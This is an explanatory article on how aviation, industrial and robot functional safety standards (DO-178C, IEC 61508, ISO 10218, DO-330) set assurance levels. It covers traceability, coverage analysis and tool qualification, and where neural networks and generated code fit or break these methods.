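# Functional Safety Standards and Machine-Learned or Automatically Generated Control Code: DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 10218

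## How functional safety standards decide how much assurance a control system needs

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. For example, a circuit that cuts a machine's motor power when somebody opens the gate performs a safety function, which is a specific action that keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it there. Rounded edges also make a machine safer, but they aren't part of functional safety because they don't depend on such a system. Software now performs many safety functions in aircraft, chemical plants and robot cells.

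DO-178C covers airborne software, IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. These standards rest on the assumption that people write requirements, programmers turn them into code, and a reviewer can trace the code to the requirements. A trained neural network does not fit that assumption, and code from a generator or a language model fits it only partly. How much this matters depends on how much assurance the system needs, which engineers determine by a definite procedure.

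### From a hazard to a level

One example of a control system is the airliner computer that turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations governs this computer. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply.

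The analysis starts with the function, before anyone examines the computer's design. Engineers list how pitch control could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers. A failure condition is minor if the computer drops a convenience mode and the pilots have slightly more to do, major if their workload increases significantly, and hazardous if it grows so heavy that nobody can rely on them to fly accurately. If the computer drives the elevator hard nose-down and holds it there, the aircraft cannot continue to a safe landing, and the FAA classes the condition as catastrophic.

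Severity then determines the permitted probability. A catastrophic condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet accumulates 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of hard-over elevators is 0.09. This agrees with the FAA's verbal version of the target, that the event should not be expected in the whole operating life of the type.

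The figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators estimated from historical records that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the rate equally among them to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

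Designers meet such a target with redundancy. They replace the single elevator computer with three that have separate power and wiring and check one another. If each channel breaks down once in 10,000 hours and the breakdowns are independent, the calculated chance of losing all three in the same hour is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹², well below the target.

### Why software gets a letter and no failure rate

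That calculation no longer holds if all three channels run the same program and the program contains a mistake. The channels receive the same inputs and compute the same wrong answer, so their outputs agree. The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent, so the three identical errors count as one failure.

Control systems can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears, cracks or corrodes. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a large population of parts yields a usable failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the IEC 61508 definition, which says that such a failure can be eliminated only by changing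 the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Replacing the unit with an identical one therefore does not help. Hardware can fail in both ways, since its design may be wrong, but software fails only systematically because code does not wear out. (If a memory chip corrupts a stored program, that is a hardware failure.) According to the report, the discipline concentrated on random failures while safety functions were implemented in hardware, and turned to systematic failures as software took over.

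A program has a failure rate of a sort, because the inputs that trigger its mistakes occur with some frequency in a given use. Showing by testing that this rate is low enough is impractical for the strictest targets and expensive for less strict ones. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing no failure in t hours of testing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs e^(−λt) to fall to 0.05 at that rate, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. For a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand rigs could finish in about four months, provided that the test conditions resembled real use and nobody changed the code during testing.

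Exhaustive testing can work for a simple device with few functions. For an integrated or complex system, the FAA accepts that it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to establish, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigor of this work increases with the severity of the possible effect on the aircraft.

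A design assurance level (DAL) expresses that rigour on a scale from A to E. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes level A as applying to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, so the elevator program is level A. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's corresponding guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), follows the same order. The system safety process assigns the minimum level from the severity of the failure conditions, and the developer then satisfies every DO-178C objective for that level.

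The 10⁻⁹ target applies to the failure condition and the hardware analysis, while the software team receives a level, given as a letter, and a list of objectives. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The belief that level A work produces software fit for a 10⁻⁹ function rests on engineering judgement and service experience, and no one has derived it. Anyone who proposes different evidence for a neural network is therefore offering an alternative to a convention, though one with a long record.

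### The other two scales

Outside aviation, the starting point is usually a separate protection system. For example, if a chemical reactor's ordinary controls lose control of the pressure once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, an independent pressure trip may fail on at most one demand in 500. IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act rarely, SIL 2 covers failure rates from one in 100 to one in 1,000 demands, so this trip falls in that band. For functions that work continuously or act often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. These bands address random hardware failure, but the SIL also determines how strict the measures against systematic failure must be, including software development techniques.

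Machinery designers more often use the performance level (PL), defined in ISO 13849-1, which runs from a to e. They determine the level needed from how serious the injury could be, how often a person is exposed, and whether that person could get out of the way. If a robot arm could crush someone who seldom enters its space but could not escape, the required level is PL d. The 2011 robot standards required PL d in all cases, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, but the 2025 editions have largely dropped that requirement.

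| SIL: dangerous failures per hour | PL: dangerous failures per hour | DAL: severity and target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | no equivalent | A: catastrophic, order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | B: hazardous, order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | C: major, order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL c: 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶; PL b: 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | D: minor, order of 10⁻³ or less |
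| no equivalent | PL a: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | E: no safety effect, no target |

The rows correspond only loosely. SIL and PL use the same unit, and machinery engineers treat SIL 2 and PL d as counterparts. The aviation column gives the probability of an effect on the aircraft from all causes together. The computers, sensors and actuators must therefore share the hard-over elevator's single budget of 10⁻⁹, whereas a SIL band applies to one safety function. The numbers also differ more further down the table, where a major failure condition may be ten to a hundred times as frequent as the adjacent SIL 2 band allows. A SIL 3 certificate does not count as DAL B approval, since the required development work differs. The FAA treats a design that meets the aviation numbers as having some evidence of compliance, which may not be enough, and it does not require the calculation for minor conditions.

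### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

DO-178C covers the planning, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance of airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C in January 2012. Like IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, DO-178C is not a law, but the FAA and EASA recognise it as a means of compliance, a method they agree is enough to show that a product meets a regulation. EASA has harmonised its guidance with the FAA's as far as practicable.

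Both agencies also state that applicants may use other methods. EASA requires an alternative to meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and be approved for each product or article. This gives learned components a legal route to approval, but a narrow one, because the applicant has to argue equivalence to a process that the component could not go through.

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies across industries to safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It is also the basis for standards in particular sectors, such as IEC 62061 for machinery, and much of its legal effect on manufacturers comes through those standards.

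ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm without a tool or a task does not yet do anything (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, from design and integration to decommissioning and disposal (ISO, 2025). It does not cover medical robots, consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, or the hazards of movement when an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile platform.

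European machinery law connects to these standards by another mechanism. It sets mandatory health and safety requirements and, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains, leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies adopt these at the request of the European Commission, which then publishes the references in the EU's Official Journal. From publication, a machine that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave this status to both parts of the 2025 robot standard on 7 September 2026, and to an amended IEC 62061.

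The status expires on 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the old Machinery Directive and the directive's list of standards lapses. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last amended on 21 October 2026, the first list under the new law was still being prepared and was expected before the end of the year. Most existing standards should reappear on it, some with restrictions where they don't cover new or changed requirements. A standard can therefore lose part of its legal force even if its text stays the same. One of the Commission's worked examples, for a rubber-processing machine, restricts the presumption of conformity for the safety and reliability of control systems.

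Under the new regulation, manufacturers that fully apply harmonised standards can also avoid third-party assessment for one group of high-risk machinery products, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG. For another group, the regulation requires third-party assessment whatever standards the manufacturer follows. That group includes safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Since 27 July 2026, as a result of an amending regulation, the machinery rules have been the primary technical framework for AI systems that perform a machine's safety function, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Before that, the main technical requirements for such systems would have come from the EU's AI Act.

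### Three places for a learned or generated component

How heavily all this bears on a neural network or a piece of generated code depends on where it sits. ISO/IEC distinguish three roles.

A machine-learned component can be part of the safety function. For example, a neural network might examine camera images for people near a robot, and the robot might stop only if the network detects someone. The network must then meet the full performance level required of the safety function, including any evidence about systematic failure which that level requires.

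A learned controller can run equipment that a separate safety function guards. For example, it can move a robot arm while a laser scanner and a conventionally developed safety controller cut the power if anyone comes close. The required assurance level then applies to the scanner and its controller, as long as the learned controller cannot interfere with them. The learned controller still affects the risk. Suppose a reactor has a safety trip that fails once in 500 demands. If a new controller let the pressure run away once a year instead of once every ten years, the trip would allow an explosion every 500 years on average instead of every 5,000. The arrangement also needs a safe state. A robot can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so a guard on a learned elevator controller must be able to fly the aircraft itself or hand control to something that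 can.

It can instead serve as a development tool. A code generator or a language model may write the elevator program without ever being on board, but any mistakes left in the code can still end up there. Someone must therefore either check the output by other means or carry out tool qualification, which means supplying evidence that the tool is reliable enough to use without those checks.

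## How control code is verified, and where a trained model breaks the method

DO-178C and IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, are both meant to prevent systematic failures by controlling how people develop software. DO-178C sets a fixed list of objectives for each level, while IEC 61508-3 lists techniques to choose from, graded by SIL. Parts of both standards are hard to apply to a neural network that performs a safety function, though fewer parts than people often suppose.

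An objective in DO-178C is a result the developer must show, such as source code that complies with the low-level requirements. Some objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than an item's author must verify the item.

| DAL | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | statements, decisions, MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | statements, decisions |
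| C | 62 | 5 | statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | none |
| E | 0 | 0 | none |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B. One is MC/DC, and the other concerns machine code that the compiler adds and that can't be traced to the source code. The number of objectives that need independence rises more, from 18 to 30, so level A mainly adds checks by a second person.

### One requirement, from the aircraft to the machine code

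Suppose a system requirement is that the elevator computer must stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, which happens when the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep and the wing loses lift. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the program does. Here, the software shall not let the elevator raise the nose any further when the aircraft is airborne and either the angle of attack is above its limit or the airspeed is below its minimum. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. They might set the angle limit at 14 degrees, fix how often the program reads the sensors, and define what it does with an invalid reading. The programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the processor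 executes.

Reviewers check the output of each step against that of the previous step. At level A, according to Zietsman, traceability runs in both directions through all four levels from system requirements to source code. An auditor can start from the stall requirement and find the code and tests for it, or trace any line of code back to its requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a finding against the applicant even if it works.

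Engineers then run the object code on tests they write from the requirements. For the angle limit, they would try values such as 13.9, 14.0 and 14.1 degrees, and readings that no working sensor could produce. At level A, they must separately verify any object code that does not trace to the source, such as a check the compiler inserted.

Suppose a developer replaces this function with a neural network trained on recorded flights in which test pilots have marked the moments when the elevator should have stopped. The system requirement stays the same.

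ISO/IEC explain that the choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors during training) replace the written specification of behaviour. The intended behaviour is then implicit in the whole collection of examples, so an auditor has no individual statements to trace. How much this matters depends on the task. ISO/IEC give the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, where nobody can clearly define all the cases in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. They note that some standards for machinery sensors define the detection of a person in measurable terms, for instance as a number of pixels that return a value within a tolerance. A developer can trace a requirement like that whatever technology the sensor uses. Stall protection is another favourable case because its inputs are a few physical quantities. A learned component can therefore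 have good top-level requirements but lack traceable requirements at the levels below.

The developer could try to fill the gap by writing down the network's architecture and every weight as low-level requirements. All the code would then trace to a requirement. A line that multiplies the third input by 0.3172, for example, would trace to the low-level requirement that gives that number. But nobody can say which part of the stall requirement calls for 0.3172 and would be violated by 0.3171. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, attribute the traceability problem to numerical parameters that people cannot interpret. DO-178C allows requirements that trace to nothing above them, called derived requirements, but the developer has to justify each one and pass it to the safety assessment. This is feasible for a sampling rate, but a safety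 engineer cannot judge a million weights one at a time.

The same weights also serve several purposes that ordinary code keeps separate. According to ISO/IEC, developers of conventional safety software map each identified risk to one or more countermeasures and usually design these not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one on its own. If the developer of the stall network adds training examples to improve its behaviour at low airspeed, training also changes the weights that determine its behaviour at steep angles, so the developer has to retest the whole network.

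Source code and object code cause much less difficulty. The code that performs inference consists of loops and arithmetic, which a reviewer can read. ISO/IEC likewise find that coding standards suit the general-purpose libraries under a network but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. A conventional review can confirm that the program runs the network faithfully, but not whether the network is any good.

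### What coverage is for

After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage, the proportion of the code's structure that the tests exercised. People sometimes take this for a measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a program, but its purpose in DO-178C is narrower. If the requirements are complete and every requirement has adequate tests, those tests should exercise all the code. A piece of code that never ran needs an explanation: either someone forgot a test or a requirement, or the code serves no requirement and should not be there. (Some code is legitimately inactive in a given aircraft, and the developer must then show that it stays inactive.)

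The stall requirement becomes the decision "A and (B or C)", where A means that the aircraft is airborne, B that the angle is too steep and C that the airspeed is too low. Statement coverage needs only one test in which the decision is true, so that the code inside it runs. Decision coverage adds a test in which it is false. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which four tests can do:

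| Test | A: airborne | B: too steep | C: too slow | Elevator limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair, so the condition that differs must have caused the change. Trying every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC typically needs eleven tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

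Suppose the programmer forgets about airspeed and writes "A and B". Tests 1 and 2 pass and achieve full decision coverage. Test 4 fails, because the aircraft is too slow and the elevator remains free. Or suppose the programmer leaves in a fourth condition from development that switches off the protection when a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no requirements-based test changes it. The coverage analysis shows that this condition has never affected the outcome, and engineers would find the flag and remove it.

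MC/DC does not catch every mistake. If the programmer uses an exclusive "or", which is true only when exactly one of B and C is true, all four tests pass. But the protection fails when the aircraft is both too steep and too slow, which is when the pilot most needs it. Reviewers and additional tests based on the requirements have to find that mistake.

### The same measurement on one layer of a network

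A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative sums with zero. In the programming language C, the whole computation fits in a few lines:

```
for (i = 0; i < n_out; i++) {
    s = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < n_in; j++)
        s = s + W[i][j] * x[j];
    if (s > 0)  y[i] = s;
    else        y[i] = 0;
}
```

Here x holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, and W and b hold the weights and biases learned in training. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its inputs are 1 and 2. The first neuron's weights are both 1, the second's are both −1, and b is zero. The sums are 3 and −3, so the outputs are 3 and 0.

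This one input executes every statement. The "if" condition is true for one neuron and false for the other, and each loop condition is true while the loop runs and false when it ends. Every decision contains only one condition, so covering both outcomes also satisfies MC/DC. A single test therefore reaches 100% on all three measures. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the same result for neural networks in general. A layer with thousands of neurons runs the same lines more often, and one input will normally take both branches of the "if".

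Swapping the two rows of weights changes the outputs to 0 and 3. The layer now gives the opposite answer, but coverage is still 100%. In a layer with thousands of neurons, filling W with random numbers would almost never lower coverage either. Coverage analysis can expose a missing test in the stall code because the program's branches correspond to clauses of the requirement. ISO/IEC identify the loss of this correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the software as the reason many existing test techniques work poorly or fail on learned models. Wanted and unwanted behaviour use the same lines of code, so there is no unexecuted line to reveal the unwanted behaviour.

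Writing out every neuron separately would expose the structure that the loop hides, but the coverage results would be hard to use. Decision coverage would require each neuron to be positive in one test and zero in another, which a modest set of inputs would usually achieve. If a neuron stayed at zero in every test, an engineer would need to determine whether a test was missing or the neuron was unintended, but no requirement defines that neuron's purpose. Covering every combination is infeasible, since 1,000 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰¹.

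Alternatives therefore measure how well the tests cover the intended inputs. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) recommends, among other evidence, showing how well the model's input space and the data cover the requirements. It lists traceability with the qualification "where applicable".

### IEC 61508-3 offers a graded menu

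The chain from requirement to code looks similar in an industrial plant. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen traces the requirement that software must shut down a reactor when pressure is too high. The architecture assigns the shutdown logic to a particular safety controller. The detailed design then names the pressure transmitter, the rack, card and channel where its signal arrives, and the channel that drives the shutdown valve, so a technician can follow the requirement to a physical terminal.

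IEC 61508-3 differs from DO-178C in how it sets the rigour. Its annexes list techniques for each stage of development, and grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), without recommendation (–) or not recommended (NR). These are some of the grades in a draft of the first edition by IEC (1997):

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |
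| Structure-based testing | R | R | HR | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists structural testing of entry points, statements, branches and MC/DC in separate rows, and highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The same draft warns that selecting techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required safety integrity, so the tables rest on professional judgement, much as DO-178C's list does.

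Independence applies to the assessors, and the recommended minimum rises with the SIL. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), reproduces these minimums: an independent person at SIL 1, a separate department at SIL 3 and a separate organisation at SIL 4.

The guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. R1 covers techniques with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as tests based on judgement. R2 requires objective criteria, such as coverage metrics, that can give high confidence that a property holds. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as formal proof. The standard suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. A coverage figure for the layer above would be objective, but it would give no confidence in the property that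 matters, so it should not count as R2 evidence about the network.

ISO/IEC went through the 2010 tables row by row and found most techniques applicable to AI elements, including nearly all the traceability rows. But this review covers only Class I elements, which can already comply with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC place both of their worked examples, a car's camera network and a warehouse robot's depth-sensing network, in Class II, where developers cannot show compliance directly and need additional methods. Even for Class I, they consider formal verification of a whole AI system hardly possible, and they suggest limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code, which the standard limits.

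### The row on artificial intelligence

The last row in the table above has had more influence than its wording warrants. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, takes the row to mean that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

Neither reading fits the text well. The row concerns AI that corrects faults, and it is in the software architecture table among techniques that help a running system detect and survive faults, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes a system that comes close to this, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Its adaptive neural network was meant partly to let the pilot keep control with normal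 inputs after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces. A network that recognises people near a robot, on an undamaged computer with working cameras, does not correct a fault in this sense.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than a prohibition, because a developer may use such a technique after recording the rationale and agreeing it with the assessor. Analog Devices quotes part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, as saying that AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". This suggests that the standard does not forbid AI. The row was already in the 1997 draft, long before deep learning became common, so it is very unlikely to have been written with today's networks in mind. ISO/IEC report that the requirement is under review for future editions.

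The broad reading still leads to roughly the right practical conclusion for most neural networks, because they have trouble meeting the rest of the standard. Lundteigen lists properties that IEC 61508-3 expects of software and that are hard to achieve with AI, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Ladkin argues that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal structure is hard to analyse, but that ordinary verification mostly suits software based on symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules. If that is right, the label "AI" has little bearing on whether software can be verified, and a large table of fitted numbers would be just as hard to verify if its developer called it statistics.

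The European standard for railway software has a table row with a broader title, covering artificial intelligence and machine learning in general, that can also be misread. A planned amendment described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would state that the table is primarily for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

### What the aviation gap analyses found

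In aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has examined the mismatch between existing standards and machine learning. The committee began work in 2019, according to the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and published its statement of concerns on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988 and ER-022. The SAE version, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews current software, hardware and system standards, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need.

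Bezzecchi and colleagues report the committee's conclusion that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. This conclusion leaves DO-178C in place for everything it can still cover, including the inference code. Several of the committee's concerns also appear in the stall example, such as behaviour defined by data and unintended behaviour that conventional methods rarely expose. The committee also raised concerns outside the chain from requirement to code, questioning whether training data would be complete, correct and representative, and whether designers and users could interpret a model's behaviour.

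It also raised concerns about fitting statistical performance measures into systems built from conventional parts. DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software, so it has no rule for using a neural network's measured error rate.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the committee's concerns. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* also found that existing practices do not address assurance requirements for the data-driven part of machine learning.

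*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored study, evaluates current and newer verification and validation methods and finds that it is still uncertain how to use learned components and certify them with confidence. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on human interaction and real-time monitoring. The study was published in June 2026, but the work ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it is less current than its publication date suggests.

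The strategies the study assessed include run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned component as it runs, and contingency management, which prepares the aircraft's response when something goes wrong. Both can limit the damage from a wrong output, but neither restores the missing link between requirements and the model's weights, so the study does not overturn the 2021 diagnosis.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

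Non-determinism is the wrong complaint about a neural network with fixed weights, though many people describe the problem that way. Zietsman says non-determinism is why aviation's requirements break down for AI, and Analog Devices mentions it as a reason for caution.

The layer above contains no random step, so it computes the same y every time if x, W, b and the order of operations are the same. Agogino and colleagues call a model static if its parameters and architecture do not change after offline training, and The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes that such a "frozen" model may be deterministic on suitable hardware. ISO/IEC agree that the algorithm itself is deterministic, although people often call its outputs probabilistic. A feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output, also stores no information about its previous input, so it is hard to see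 why ISO/IEC call stateless design inappropriate for AI elements.

The complaint does apply to some systems. Zietsman's example is a model that samples its output, as language models commonly do, so the same input can produce different answers. A controller that keeps learning in flight may also respond differently than it did in testing.

Hardware can also cause small differences, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 100 million, −100 million and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A processor that divides a sum among parallel units may change the order from run to run. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order, which slows the computation somewhat.

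Repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a failure and investigate it. But it also makes a wrong answer a systematic failure, which redundant copies of the network would all repeat.

When testing a trained network, the tester has no reason to believe that one result holds for other inputs. In the stall code, every angle above 14 degrees follows the same branch, so a few tests near the limit can represent the rest, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. Nobody can find such a division by reading a trained network's weights. The network may consistently respond correctly at 14.1 and 14.3 degrees but wrongly at 14.2.

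Most perception tasks have too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. A developer who reports that a network is 99.9% accurate is therefore estimating how often it errs across a population of inputs, and the estimate depends on how well the test data represent that population.

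## Development tools and the code they generate

Developers now rarely write all of an aircraft's control code by hand. They draw a diagram, a generator turns it into C, and a compiler turns the C into object code. Other tools check the code against coding rules or measure test coverage. A conventional generator applies translation rules that its makers wrote down and can test, so it is much easier to assure than a trained network. But a mistake in one rule can put the same error into every program generated with that rule.

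The standards share a basic rule that a tool needs qualification when developers rely on its output without checking it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, applies this to any automated tool that achieves a DO-178C objective. A text editor needs no qualification, because people review what they type into it. According to DO-178C, as quoted in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, qualification aims to provide confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. A tool can therefore meet this aim without being perfect.

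### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C classifies tools by the harm an error in them could do. Criterion 1 covers a tool that could insert an error because its output becomes part of the airborne software. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool that could miss an error and whose result the developer uses to justify dropping work beyond the check itself. Criterion 3 covers a checking tool that could miss an error but replaces only the check it performs. The criterion and the design assurance level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest.

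| Use of the tool | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Some analysers can show, without running a program, that the program never divides by zero. If the developer uses such an analyser only to replace a manual search for these divisions, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also removes the code that would have handled a division by zero in flight, criterion 2 applies, and at DAL A or B the analyser needs TQL-4. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and a criterion 2 tool removes one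 of them. A developer who can't obtain the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the analyser at TQL-5, but then has to keep the code that handles a division by zero.

The criterion depends on how a project uses the tool. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* puts an unqualified code generator under criterion 1 and a qualified one under criterion 2, on the grounds that the qualified one reduces the work of verifying code. This looks like a mistake, because the qualified generator's output still flies. Pothon treats code generators as the main, and perhaps the only, example of criterion 1. (A language model that writes flight code would meet criterion 1 for the same reason.)

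### What DO-330 requires

DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, sets the objectives for each TQL. At TQL-5, the tool's users can do all the qualification work without data from its maker. They write down what the tool must do in their project, install it on the computers they will use, and test it there. For a coverage tool, they might run it on small programs whose coverage they have worked out by hand, including some with code that the tests never reach. They also control which version they use and check whether any known bugs could undermine the results. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains that DO-330 requests a separate tool qualification plan only for TQL-1 to TQL-4.

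At TQL-1, the maker must develop the tool much as a supplier develops level A flight software. The maker writes requirements for every function, including those a particular user doesn't need, and refines them into low-level requirements. Engineers then trace the source code to the low-level requirements and test it to full MC/DC, and many of the checks require independence. The requirements must also define what the tool does when something goes wrong. For example, a generator that receives an invalid diagram should stop instead of producing wrong code.

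According to Pothon, DO-330, unlike DO-178C, does not require a tool's developer to look for object code that the compiler added to the tool. It focuses instead on external components, such as the routines that read files and allocate memory. At TQL-1, the tests must exercise every function of these components that the tool uses.

Between those extremes, the required evidence increases with each level. According to Holloway and Graydon, TQL-4 adds a full set of tool requirements and tests that cover them, TQL-3 adds low-level requirements and statement coverage, and TQL-2 adds decision coverage and requires independence for 16 objectives. The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 matters most to a buyer because, at TQL-4 and stricter levels, the maker usually has to supply evidence of how it built the tool.

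Pothon explains that in aviation, a tool's qualification holds only for a specific system, whose certification plan states how the developer intends to use the tool. Vendors therefore sell kits of requirements, tests and expected results that each customer completes for its own project. A certificate from TÜV, the German inspection bodies, has no bearing on a DO-330 project, according to LDRA, though it can save a good deal of work outside aviation.

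### One generator in two projects

Suppose two teams use the same generator for the stall-protection function at level A. Each draws a diagram in which an "or" block combines two comparisons, one for angle and one for airspeed, and an "and" block combines the result with the airborne signal. Because of a fault, the generator omits the second input of an "or" block in some arrangements, so the C code ignores airspeed.

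The first team treats the generated C as if a new programmer had written it. A reviewer compares it line by line with the diagram, matching code to each block. Engineers run low-level tests on the object code, and one test fails, revealing a fault when the aircraft is too slow but not too steep. The team would have found this fault however poorly the generator was made, so the generator needs no qualification.

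The second team skips the source review and the low-level tests because the generator has always translated diagrams correctly. The generator's output goes into the aircraft without those checks, so criterion 1 applies and the generator needs TQL-1. If the function were only DAL C, the same use of the generator would require TQL-3.

The second team would still test the program against its high-level requirements, which mention airspeed, so the tests would probably reveal this fault. They would be less likely to reveal a fault that only affected, say, how the program rounds a value inside a filter. An appendix to DO-330 discusses whether a project can justify a lower TQL when other activities would probably catch the same errors. The certification authority has to agree to the lower TQL, and Pothon doubts that the discussion will be any easier to apply than the note it replaced.

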